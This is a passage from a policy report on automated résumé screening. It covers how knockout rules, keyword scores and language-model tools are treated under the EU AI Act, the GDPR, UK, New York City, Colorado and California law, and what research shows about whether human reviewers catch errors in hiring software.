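0.85⁵ ÷ 0.90⁵ = 44% ÷ 59% = 0.75

An employer that tested its questions one at a time would miss this, and New York City would not require any testing.

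A weighted keyword score gives a résumé points for certain words. It might give five points for "forklift", three for "warehouse" and two for "safety", and reject any résumé that totals below seven. If the recruiter chose the words and the points, the score is a fixed rule. If software calculated the points from past hires, the score meets New York's technical definition even if the recruiter chose the words, because a computer identified the inputs' importance. The two versions could use nearly identical points and reject the same people, and an applicant could not tell which one the employer used.

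In the EU, even the learned version probably counts as AI. The Commission's guidelines classify a spam filter as AI if it learned from emails that people had labelled "spam" or "not spam", and a score that learned from résumés labelled "hired" or "not hired" works in much the same way. A vendor might still argue that the score is exempt, because the guidelines exclude some systems that improve or speed up "well established" methods such as logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that could calculate the points. But the Commission excludes those systems because they improve computational performance rather than how a system makes decisions.

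### Rules that a language model writes or reads

A recruiter could ask a chatbot to suggest knockout questions for a warehouse job. Suppose the chatbot proposes rejecting anyone without a driving licence, and the recruiter copies this into the hiring system without considering whether the job involves driving. The software then applies the rule as it would if the recruiter had written it.

The employer could say that a person adopted the rule and the software infers nothing when it runs. The applicant could reply that natural persons did not "solely" define the rule. The Commission's guidelines give the applicant some support, because under them a system can count as AI even if the inference happened only during development. The applicant's argument is weaker the more carefully the recruiter checked and edited the suggestion.

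The chatbot's role may be easier to regulate than the knockout rule. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems exempt AI that writes a job description using tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen, but classify AI as high-risk if it generates the necessary qualifications from a general description of the job. This approach makes sense for knockout questions too, because whoever chooses the qualifications decides whom the rule will reject.

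Language models can also classify the answers. Suppose the form asks applicants to describe their forklift experience, a model labels each answer "sufficient" or "insufficient", and a fixed rule rejects the second group. A vendor may still sell this as a knockout question, but the result now depends on how the model classifies the text. Every definition in the table should cover the model. The Commission's draft gives a similar example of a high-risk system, one that scores written or spoken answers and ranks applicants for interview.

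### Splitting one process into exempt parts

An employer might try to avoid the AI Act by replacing its ranking model with smaller tools. AI could extract each applicant's years of experience from the résumé into a database, and a fixed rule could then reject everyone with less than three years. Taken separately, the extraction tool may be exempt because it only organises information, and the rule may not be AI. Together they reject applicants based on data an AI system extracted, including applicants whose dates it got wrong.

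The Commission's draft assesses split systems as a whole, but that passage refers to several *AI systems* that form a larger one, so an employer could argue that a plain rule is not an AI system and falls outside it. The draft's condition for exempting a separate module is more useful to an applicant. The extracted number decides the individual case, so the extraction tool should lose its exemption even though the rule remains outside the Act.

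The same reasoning could apply to the exempt tool that checks an applicant's professional licence against an official register. In the Commission's example, HR or legal staff follow up any problems. If an employer instead rejected everyone whose result was "not confirmed", an applicant who had changed their surname could be turned down because the names did not match.

According to the European Commission, a vendor cannot protect itself by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes those uses. Colorado's law also gives duties to a company that makes a component intended for a covered tool, unless someone builds the component into such a tool without the company's knowledge.

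Employers can still avoid some regulation by splitting screening among several programs if each applies only a simple rule. An employer that screens only with licence questions and keyword searches could reject most applicants without using anything that the AI Act or New York City regulates. This is harder under Article 22 of the GDPR, because it applies to the rejection however many programs produced it.

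### The age cut-offs at iTutorGroup

Discrimination law can apply to a fixed screening rule whether or not the rule counts as AI. In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, the EEOC sued a company that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC, the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The rule allegedly excluded more than 200 qualified applicants.

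One applicant reportedly discovered the rule by applying twice. She was rejected when she gave her real date of birth, then offered an interview when she gave a later date on an otherwise identical application. This test works well on a fixed cut-off because changing one answer reverses the result. In a model that weighs hundreds of features, changing the date might move an applicant only a few places in the ranking.

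iTutorGroup settled in 2023 for $365,000, to be shared among the rejected applicants, and denied wrongdoing. With more than 200 people entitled to a share, the average was below $1,825. The settlement set no precedent, but the legal theory was simple. A rule that rejects people because of their age is intentional discrimination, so the EEOC did not need to prove disparate impact, and the federal retreat from that doctrine does not protect employers with such rules.

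Lawyers widely called this the EEOC's first settlement over AI in hiring, although the alleged rule only compared a date of birth with a cut-off. The same rule would probably fall outside the AI Act, and New York City would not require an audit of it. A New York audit would not check for age discrimination anyway, because it covers only sex, race and ethnicity.

Most knockout questions are harder to challenge because they do not mention a protected group. An applicant rejected for lacking a licence, for example, would normally have to rely on disparate impact. Discrimination law also does not help an applicant wrongly rejected by a badly written search if the search makes that mistake equally often for every group.

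### Whether simple rules should be exempt

There is a good case for exempting simple rules from laws written for AI. An employer can read a fixed rule, explain it in one sentence and predict its result for any applicant. The rule consistently applies a criterion that a person chose, whereas a tired recruiter might overlook a missing licence. If the law requires forklift drivers to have a licence, asking a recruiter to confirm each rejection would add little. Technical documentation and bias audits would also cost a small employer far more than the knockout question itself.

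But usually only the employer knows the rule. Applicants can see the licence question but not that answering "no" means immediate rejection, and they cannot see a keyword search.

The rule also doesn't always apply the criterion a person chose. The recruiter in the example wanted licensed drivers, but the search selected for certain words. A criterion chosen by a person can also be unfair, as iTutorGroup's age cut-offs allegedly were. A bad rule keeps rejecting everyone it wrongly catches until somebody changes it, whereas a model's errors may vary from one applicant to the next.

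These objections justify telling rejected applicants which rule they failed and letting them correct a mistake, but not applying the whole AI Act to a yes-or-no question. Employers could do both more easily with a fixed rule than with a model, because they already know the exact reason for the rejection. But the exemptions in the AI Act and New York City's law remove the duty to explain along with the duties that make sense only for complex software.

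## Whether human reviewers change automated decisions

A recruiter can check a knockout rule by looking at a single answer but has much less to check when reviewing a score. Laws that rely on human review assume that a person with enough authority, information and time will notice the software's mistakes and correct them. Research supports this assumption only under some conditions.

### Green's critique of human oversight

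In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance and other documents on government software. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for meaningful human input.

Green's first objection is that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. People follow bad advice and reject good advice, so a reviewer who is free to override the software may make its results worse. American judges, for example, often overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

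The second objection is that requiring a reviewer can legitimise a flawed tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses software to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county said the tool had few, if any, unintended adverse effects because staff used their own discretion. If the software is wrong, an agency can blame the employee who failed to notice. Workday makes the related argument that its customers, not its software, make the hiring decisions.

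Green criticizes careful human review as well as review in name only. He proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm. He wrote about governments but thinks much of his analysis applies elsewhere. None of the main hiring laws in the EU, the UK or the United States appears to require employers to test whether their reviewers catch errors.

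### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested human oversight on 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in a three-step experiment (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

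The researchers then trained models to predict how well an applicant would do. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality among other details, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

Finally, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. HR staff chose whom to hire for the adding task, and bankers chose whom to lend money to. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair AI's grades, and a third saw the generic AI's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on its AI could lead them to discriminate. The researchers paid each professional based on how well one of their chosen applicants performed.

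Even when the AI most strongly recommended one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one.

| Who chose | Average sums solved by those hired | Average repaid on a loan of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
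| Fair AI alone | 61.2 | 114.9 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Generic AI alone | 64.8 | 119.8 |

The professionals did no better with AI than without it, and would have done better by following it. But the experiment probably overstates the AI's advantage, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same 528 applicants. Recruiters also have no special insight into who adds numbers quickly, so their expertise was of little use.

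Although the professionals mostly ignored the AI, its bias still affected whom they chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women, while the generic AI made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. Two accounts of the experiment differ slightly on how the generic AI affected gender preferences. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that it turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. The longer report says in one place that it only reduced the preference overall, and describes a reversal among male professionals.

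Even a small influence on reviewers can cause a disparity. Suppose a tool recommends the man in every pair of one man and one woman, and reviewers who would otherwise choose men and women equally often follow it 55% of the time. They pick 45 women for every 55 men, a ratio of 0.82, barely above the four-fifths benchmark.

The researchers interpret their results as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The professionals overrode the fair AI partly to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred. The Joint Research Centre's own summaries are both accurate but emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) states that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they followed biased and fair AI equally.

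Like some of the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed, the professionals judged their own reliance on the AI poorly. How much they said they relied on it was not significantly related to how often they followed it. Article 14 of the AI Act expects systems to make awareness of automation bias possible. That awareness may also achieve little, since an explicit warning did not make people follow the generic AI less than the fair one.

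Reviewers can also follow biased advice closely. In the 2025 study *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés of similar quality for 16 occupations. Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally without AI, but when a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The participants were not HR professionals, and they had little reason to disagree with the AI because the résumés were so similar.

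### Review in real organisations

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most studies of oversight are largely conceptual or use artificial tasks, and that research on real workplaces is only beginning. No published study seems to report both how often recruiters override a hiring tool and how long they spend on each application. Employers and vendors may have this information in their logs, but they have little reason to publish it.

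Public bodies provide better-documented cases. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EU institutions' data protection regulator, the EDPS, describes software that Poland's employment service used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

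Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The Polish advisers and the Australian staff both had formal authority to intervene, so both would have qualified as reviewers under a law that required only that authority.

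### Why review becomes nominal

Recruiters often see only the applicants the software puts forward, so they can correct scores that are too high but rarely those that are too low. If a recruiter who saw only the top 50 applicants rejected ten weak ones, the employer's log would contain ten overrides. These would look like evidence of effective review even if the model had wrongly ranked ten strong candidates below 50th.

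The software may also have shaped the standards the recruiter applies. One recruitment director told Surati and colleagues that his team used Google's Gemini to turn conversations with hiring managers into interview questions and scoring rubrics, with little further work. If an AI has misunderstood the job, a recruiter who follows its rubric will probably repeat the mistake.

Overriding a score is usually more work than accepting it, because a recruiter can often accept with one click but must explain an override. Recruiters may also fear the consequences if they override the software and it turns out to have been right. If a new hire fails, a manager can ask why the recruiter overrode a low score, but will rarely ask why the recruiter followed a high one.

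Employers can worsen this imbalance while trying to improve oversight. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends recording and analysing every override, recording rates of agreement, and auditing a sample of decisions. An employer that recorded and analysed only overrides would question recruiters who disagreed with the system and leave alone those who always agreed. Asking recruiters to explain a random sample of all decisions would be fairer.

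Time targets add to the pressure. Suppose an employer expects a recruiter to process 60 applications an hour, and agreeing takes 30 seconds while an override takes three and a half minutes. The recruiter can override the software ten times an hour and still meet the target:

(50 × 0.5) + (10 × 3.5) = 60 minutes

A recruiter with time for only ten overrides would fall behind by making an eleventh, however many mistakes the software had made. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), reviewers have real authority only if overriding the software does not harm their careers when the employer measures how many cases they process. The EDPS checklist also recommends a maximum workload for each shift.

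Recruiters rarely learn about the good applicants they rejected. An employer can see when a new employee performs badly, but not when a strong applicant ranked 400th takes a job elsewhere. A series of good hires may therefore increase recruiters' trust in the software, even though those hires provide no information about the people it excluded. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre study complained that without feedback they could not judge the AI's performance or their own.

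Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to check the software. Surati and colleagues found signs of this in recruiting, especially among junior staff.

### When reviewers correct errors

Some reviewers do catch mistakes. Green acknowledges an evaluation of the Allegheny tool in which staff overrode many of its errors. One plausible reason is that they also had details from the person who called to report a concern. A recruiter with a work sample or interview notes has a similar advantage over one who reads only an AI summary.

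People may be most useful in unusual cases. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. An employer could ask recruiters to focus on borderline scores and unconventional careers. But they would then miss good applicants with ordinary résumés who get very low scores from the model.

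Judging an application before seeing its score should also help. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. The study suggests that wrong AI advice can mislead people who would otherwise have judged correctly. If recruiters record their own ratings first, the employer has a record of their unaided judgement and can see who changed their mind after seeing the score.

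Explaining the score to reviewers is a less dependable remedy. The EDPS also cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. They chose less accurately when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. Colorado requires reviewers to know the main factors behind a score, which should help them check it, but a plausible list of factors could also make a bad score more convincing.

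Training may reduce some bias. Wilson and colleagues found that participants who took a test of unconscious associations before screening could be 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job.

Checking a random sample of rejected applicants would address the missing feedback. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate and recommends including both positive and negative outcomes. In the invented vacancy, 10% of the 650 lower-ranked applicants is 65 people, and reading their files for five minutes each would take about five and a half hours. If 30 of the 650 deserved an interview, the sample would contain three on average and miss all 30 about 4% of the time. Finding even one would give the employer a reason to examine the ranking and perhaps read more files.

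Some problems appear only across many applicants. In a hiring example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes one overseer who checks individual video interviews for poor sound or an accent the software may have misunderstood, and another who watches for shifts in suitability ratings between groups.

### Why override rates are not enough

A low override rate may reflect an accurate tool or a careless reviewer. The rate depends on three things:

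override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

Here *e* is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer reverses. An employer cannot work out *e*, *c* and *w* from the override rate alone. Two invented employers, each with 1,000 decisions, show how much this matters.

| | Accurate tool, careful reviewer | Poor tool, careless reviewer |
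|---|---|---|
| Software errors | 20 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 16 | 10 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer reverses | 4 | 10 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 8 | 200 |

The second reviewer overrides decisions at the same rate as the first but leaves 25 times as many wrong decisions. This reviewer corrects ten errors and introduces ten new ones, so the total number of errors does not change.

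A high override rate can mislead too. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals rejected nearly half of the AI's strongest recommendations without choosing better applicants. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends considering correction rates alongside the reasons for them, the time reviewers spent and a close reading of individual cases. According to the EDPS checklist, frequent justified overrides suggest that the tool is not good enough to use.

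Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that the early position of the UK regulator, the ICO, was that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the software and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. A low rate of disagreement was not enough on its own to flag a reviewer.

Planted errors can show which employer in the table has the careful reviewer. If each employer added 40 applications with deliberately wrong scores and the reviewers' detection rates stayed the same, the careful reviewer would catch about 32 and the careless one about two. Each employer should also include correctly scored applications, because a reviewer who reversed every decision would catch all 40 errors. The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies regularly and measuring how accurately and quickly staff respond,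 as long as the test does not harm anyone or impair their work. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, suggests similar "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

In hiring, an employer could test recruiters by disguising the applications of people who later did well in the job, giving them low scores and placing them among the applicants recruiters usually reject. The recruiter in the invented vacancy would catch none of them, having rejected those applicants in bulk without opening their files. The same recruiter might do very well on the test if the employer planted errors only in the top 50.

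When reviewers are tested with planted errors, they may recognise a planted application or read more carefully because they expect a test, and obvious errors will make them look better than they are. The results could still help an honest employer. In Colorado, an employer with an accurate tool will have few cases of reviewers overruling it to offer as evidence of independent review, but it could show that its recruiters catch most planted errors.

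## One rejected applicant under each law

The hypothetical employer rejected 950 of its 1,000 applicants without anyone opening their files. Two of them, Ruth and Dennis, would have very different rights depending on where they applied. Ruth holds the licence the job requires, but she was rejected automatically because she clicked "no" by mistake on a knockout question about it. Dennis passed the knockout questions, but the model ranked him 400th because it missed experience that a careful reader would have noticed.

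In the original example, a recruiter confirmed the rejections of the 650 lower-ranked applicants with one click. Suppose for now that the software sends the rejections without that confirmation. The employer is a private company that built its own model, which uses no sensitive data.

| Law | Covers Ruth? | Covers Dennis? | Must a person act first? | Review on request? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
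| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, if an exception applies | Data protection authorities, courts |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | No, according to the ICO | Yes | No | Yes | ICO, courts |
| EU AI Act (**from 2 December 2027**) | No | Yes | No, but someone must oversee the system | No, only an explanation | National authorities |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No | Yes | No | No | City consumer agency |
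| Colorado's 2026 law (**from 1 January 2027**) | Probably | Yes | No | If commercially reasonable | Attorney general |
| California privacy rules (**ADMT duties from 1 January 2027**) | Yes | Yes | No | Not if the hiring exception applies | Privacy agency, attorney general |
| California civil rights rules | Yes | Yes | No | No | State civil rights agency, courts |
| Illinois ban on discriminatory AI | Probably not | Yes | No | No | State human rights agency, courts |
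| US federal discrimination law | Yes | Yes | No | No | EEOC, courts |

In the last three rows, Ruth and Dennis would still have to show discrimination. The Platform Work Directive doesn't apply to an ordinary employer, and the Illinois video law doesn't apply because nobody recorded an interview. Colorado's start date is slightly uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

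Only the GDPR can require a person to act before the software rejects Ruth or Dennis. The employer has a better case for an exception with Ruth.

According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's privacy rules apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, hold personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or make more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's law has no such threshold and also covers non-profits. A small charity would therefore owe Dennis a notice in Colorado but not in California.

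Ruth's rejection is easier to put right than Dennis's, because the employer only needs to check her licence. In the ICO's view, though, UK law gives a right to human intervention to Dennis but not to Ruth. Colorado lets applicants correct facts but not scores, so Ruth can correct her answer but Dennis cannot correct his ranking. Under the August draft of the state's rules, as Fisher Phillips described it, the employer would also have had to tell Ruth that a single answer triggered her rejection, and tell Dennis his score.

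The employer might still argue that it rejected Ruth because of its licence requirement, not because of its software. The October draft let employers use consistently applied hard cut-offs to rebut the presumption that software influenced a decision, according to Crenshaw, who wanted the state to exempt fixed if-then rules altogether. The argument shouldn't work in Dennis's case, because although a rule that nobody below 50th place advances is also a hard cut-off, it depends entirely on the model's ranking.

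### Changing one fact at a time

None of the following changes affects Ruth, whom the software rejected before it scored anyone. For Dennis, some laws stop applying.

| Does the law still cover Dennis's rejection? | A recruiter clicks to confirm | The recruiter opens each file for ten seconds | The score is one of three criteria | A vendor produces the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Probably | No, if people properly assess the rest | Yes |
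| UK Articles 22A–22D | Yes | Probably | No, if people properly assess the rest | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York City | Yes | Unclear | No, if another criterion weighs as much | Yes |
| Colorado | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, but who owes the duties is unclear |
| California privacy rules | Yes | Probably | No, if people properly assess the rest | Yes |
| Discrimination laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

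**The click** changes none of the answers. European regulators, the ICO and California's privacy agency all require human involvement to be more than a formality, and in New York City a click adds no new factor to the decision. But the employer's records now show that a recruiter rejected Dennis, which he may find hard to disprove. Under Illinois's video law, a click might be enough for an employer to avoid its reporting duty.

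At 240 words a minute, a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each file can read about 40 words of it. That should not count as proper review anywhere, although only Colorado's rules expressly address review time. In New York City, a rating based on such a short review could still take the tool outside the law if the rating counted as much as the software's score.

**Making the score one of three criteria** has the largest effect. Suppose the employer bases its first cut on the software's score (33%), a recruiter's rating of the résumé (34%) and a work sample marked by a person (33%). If both people do their jobs properly, Dennis's rejection is probably no longer solely automated in the EU or the UK, and California's privacy rules no longer apply. Under SCHUFA, the rejection might still count as solely automated if the score settles almost every case. If software also produces the other two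 ratings, only New York City's law stops applying.

In Colorado, the answer depends on whether the other two criteria are counted together or separately. The Colorado Department of Law proposed two tests in August. Under the first, a score could matter even if other factors mattered more, while under the second it could be too minor to count if other factors "played a significantly larger role". The October draft adopted the second test, according to Crenshaw. The other two criteria together have twice the score's weight, but neither is significantly larger by itself. The second test also treats a factor as minor if it is not "substantial", a word that legislators had left out of the new law's definition. An applicant could fairly object that a score worth a third of the total is not minor in the ordinary sense, because it can decide a close contest.

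**A vendor's score** more often gives Dennis another possible defendant than removes one. Under SCHUFA, the vendor may be making the decision if it rates candidates independently and the employer relies heavily on the rating. UK law covers a decision taken "by or on behalf of" the employer. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", so an employer that is the controller cannot just refer Dennis to the vendor. In the United States, the vendor may be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent, and federal consumer-report law might apply if the vendor researched Dennis online.

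Under the AI Act, the vendor would take over the provider's duties, while an employer that uses the system would keep the deployer's duties. Colorado's statute doesn't expressly address an outside company that runs the software and sends the employer only the results. The Department of Law asked the public who should owe applicants their notices and reviews in that case, including when a staffing agency deals with the applicants directly. Fisher Phillips warns that an employer that buys the software but sets its own scoring thresholds could also count as a developer and have a developer's duties.

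### What real review costs

The following figures are an illustration, and the reading times and number of requests are assumptions.

- Reading 650 files for three minutes each takes 32.5 hours.
- Opening 650 files for ten seconds each takes 1.8 hours.
- If 2% of the 950 rejected applicants ask for review, 19 reviews of 15 minutes each take 4.75 hours.

Three minutes, less than the five assumed in earlier estimates, is enough for about 720 words, roughly a two-page résumé.

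If a law exempts decisions that had human involvement beforehand, an employer that skims the files saves almost 31 hours compared with one that reads them. Requiring evidence of what the reviewer did makes skimming riskier, but it also makes honest review take longer. If a recruiter spent one minute per file writing down reasons, 650 files would take almost 11 more hours.

When applicants can only ask for review afterwards, an employer saves 15 minutes for each person who doesn't ask, so it has a reason to write a vague notice or make the request form hard to find. About 14% of rejected applicants (130 people) would have to ask before these reviews took as long as reading all 650 files. UK employers told the ICO that challenges were rare.

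Review on request takes less time overall than reading every file, but it finds fewer mistakes. Suppose 30 of the 650 deserved an interview and a reviewer would recognise all of them. Reading all the files would take just over an hour for each mistake found. If 2% of the 650 asked for review, regardless of how well qualified they were, the 13 requests would include fewer than one of the 30 on average. Each mistake found would take about five and a half hours, and at least 29 of the 30 would usually remain rejected. The results would be better if people like Dennis, who have good reason to think the software was wrong, were more likely to ask.

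Employers in Colorado can either review every file well enough to rebut the presumption, or accept that the law applies and offer review afterwards. Crenshaw argued that the October draft weakened the incentive for human review, because it presumed influence even when a trained reviewer had independently reached the same result as the software. This overstates the problem, since an employer with evidence of that review could rebut the presumption. But the objection is partly justified, because reading and documenting 650 files would take about 43 hours, while 19 reviews afterwards would take 4.75 hours, plus the time needed to send notices and keep records.

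Delay could matter more to an employer than staff time. Fisher Phillips estimated that, under the August draft, a single request for review could keep a vacancy open for about two months. An employer that urgently needed someone might therefore prefer to read the files before deciding.

### Five kinds of loophole

| Way out | Open under | Closed or less open under |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement removes coverage | GDPR, UK law and California privacy rules, if the review is real; Colorado, if the employer can prove it; New York City, if another factor weighs as much as the score | AI Act, discrimination laws |
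| The technology or step falls outside a definition | AI Act, New York City, probably Illinois; UK law for knockout questions, according to the ICO; Colorado for databases | GDPR, both sets of California rules, federal discrimination law |
| The right to review has a qualifier | Colorado, California privacy rules, New York City | GDPR, UK law |
| The company decides whether it is covered | GDPR, UK law, AI Act, New York City, Colorado, California privacy rules | Discrimination laws |
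| Enforcement is weak | New York City, Colorado, Illinois video law; UK law, according to critics | GDPR, most discrimination laws |

Human involvement is a loophole only when it takes much less work than real review. In the EU, the UK and California, an employer that honestly uses human involvement to avoid the rules on automated decisions has to read Dennis's application, which is what he wanted. In New York City, an employer can avoid the city's rules by changing the weights in a formula.

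Technical definitions do more to exclude Ruth than Dennis. But if an employer replaced its ranking model with a keyword search that a recruiter wrote, Dennis's rejection would probably also fall outside the AI Act and New York City's law, though not outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

Qualifiers matter only where a law mentions review or an alternative process, as Colorado's and New York City's do. Under the GDPR, an employer that relies on the contract exception must let Dennis obtain human intervention, while under California's privacy rules, an employer that relies on the hiring exception need not offer him an opt-out or an appeal.

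Self-assessment makes the other loopholes harder to detect, because an employer that wrongly believes it is exempt won't notify Ruth or Dennis. Employers also have reasons to keep evidence private. Fisher Phillips warned that public comments on Colorado's rules could become evidence if they revealed how often a company's reviewers overrode its software, and suggested commenting through a trade association. Discrimination laws depend less on self-assessment, because a court can examine the result whatever the employer believed about its software.

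The laws differ most in whether applicants can enforce them themselves. Applicants can sue under the GDPR, UK data protection law and most discrimination laws, though few can afford to. In New York City and Colorado, they depend on an agency to enforce the rules on automated screening. The UK regulator has indicated that it may prioritise systems that lack transparency or fail to offer meaningful human intervention, according to DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026). GDPR fines can be large, but they can take years to arrive. The Dutch regulator fined Uber six years after the original complaint.

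Starting in January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the office filed and how many employers and vendors received time to correct a violation. Those figures will not include employers that wrongly treated themselves as exempt and never came to the office's attention.
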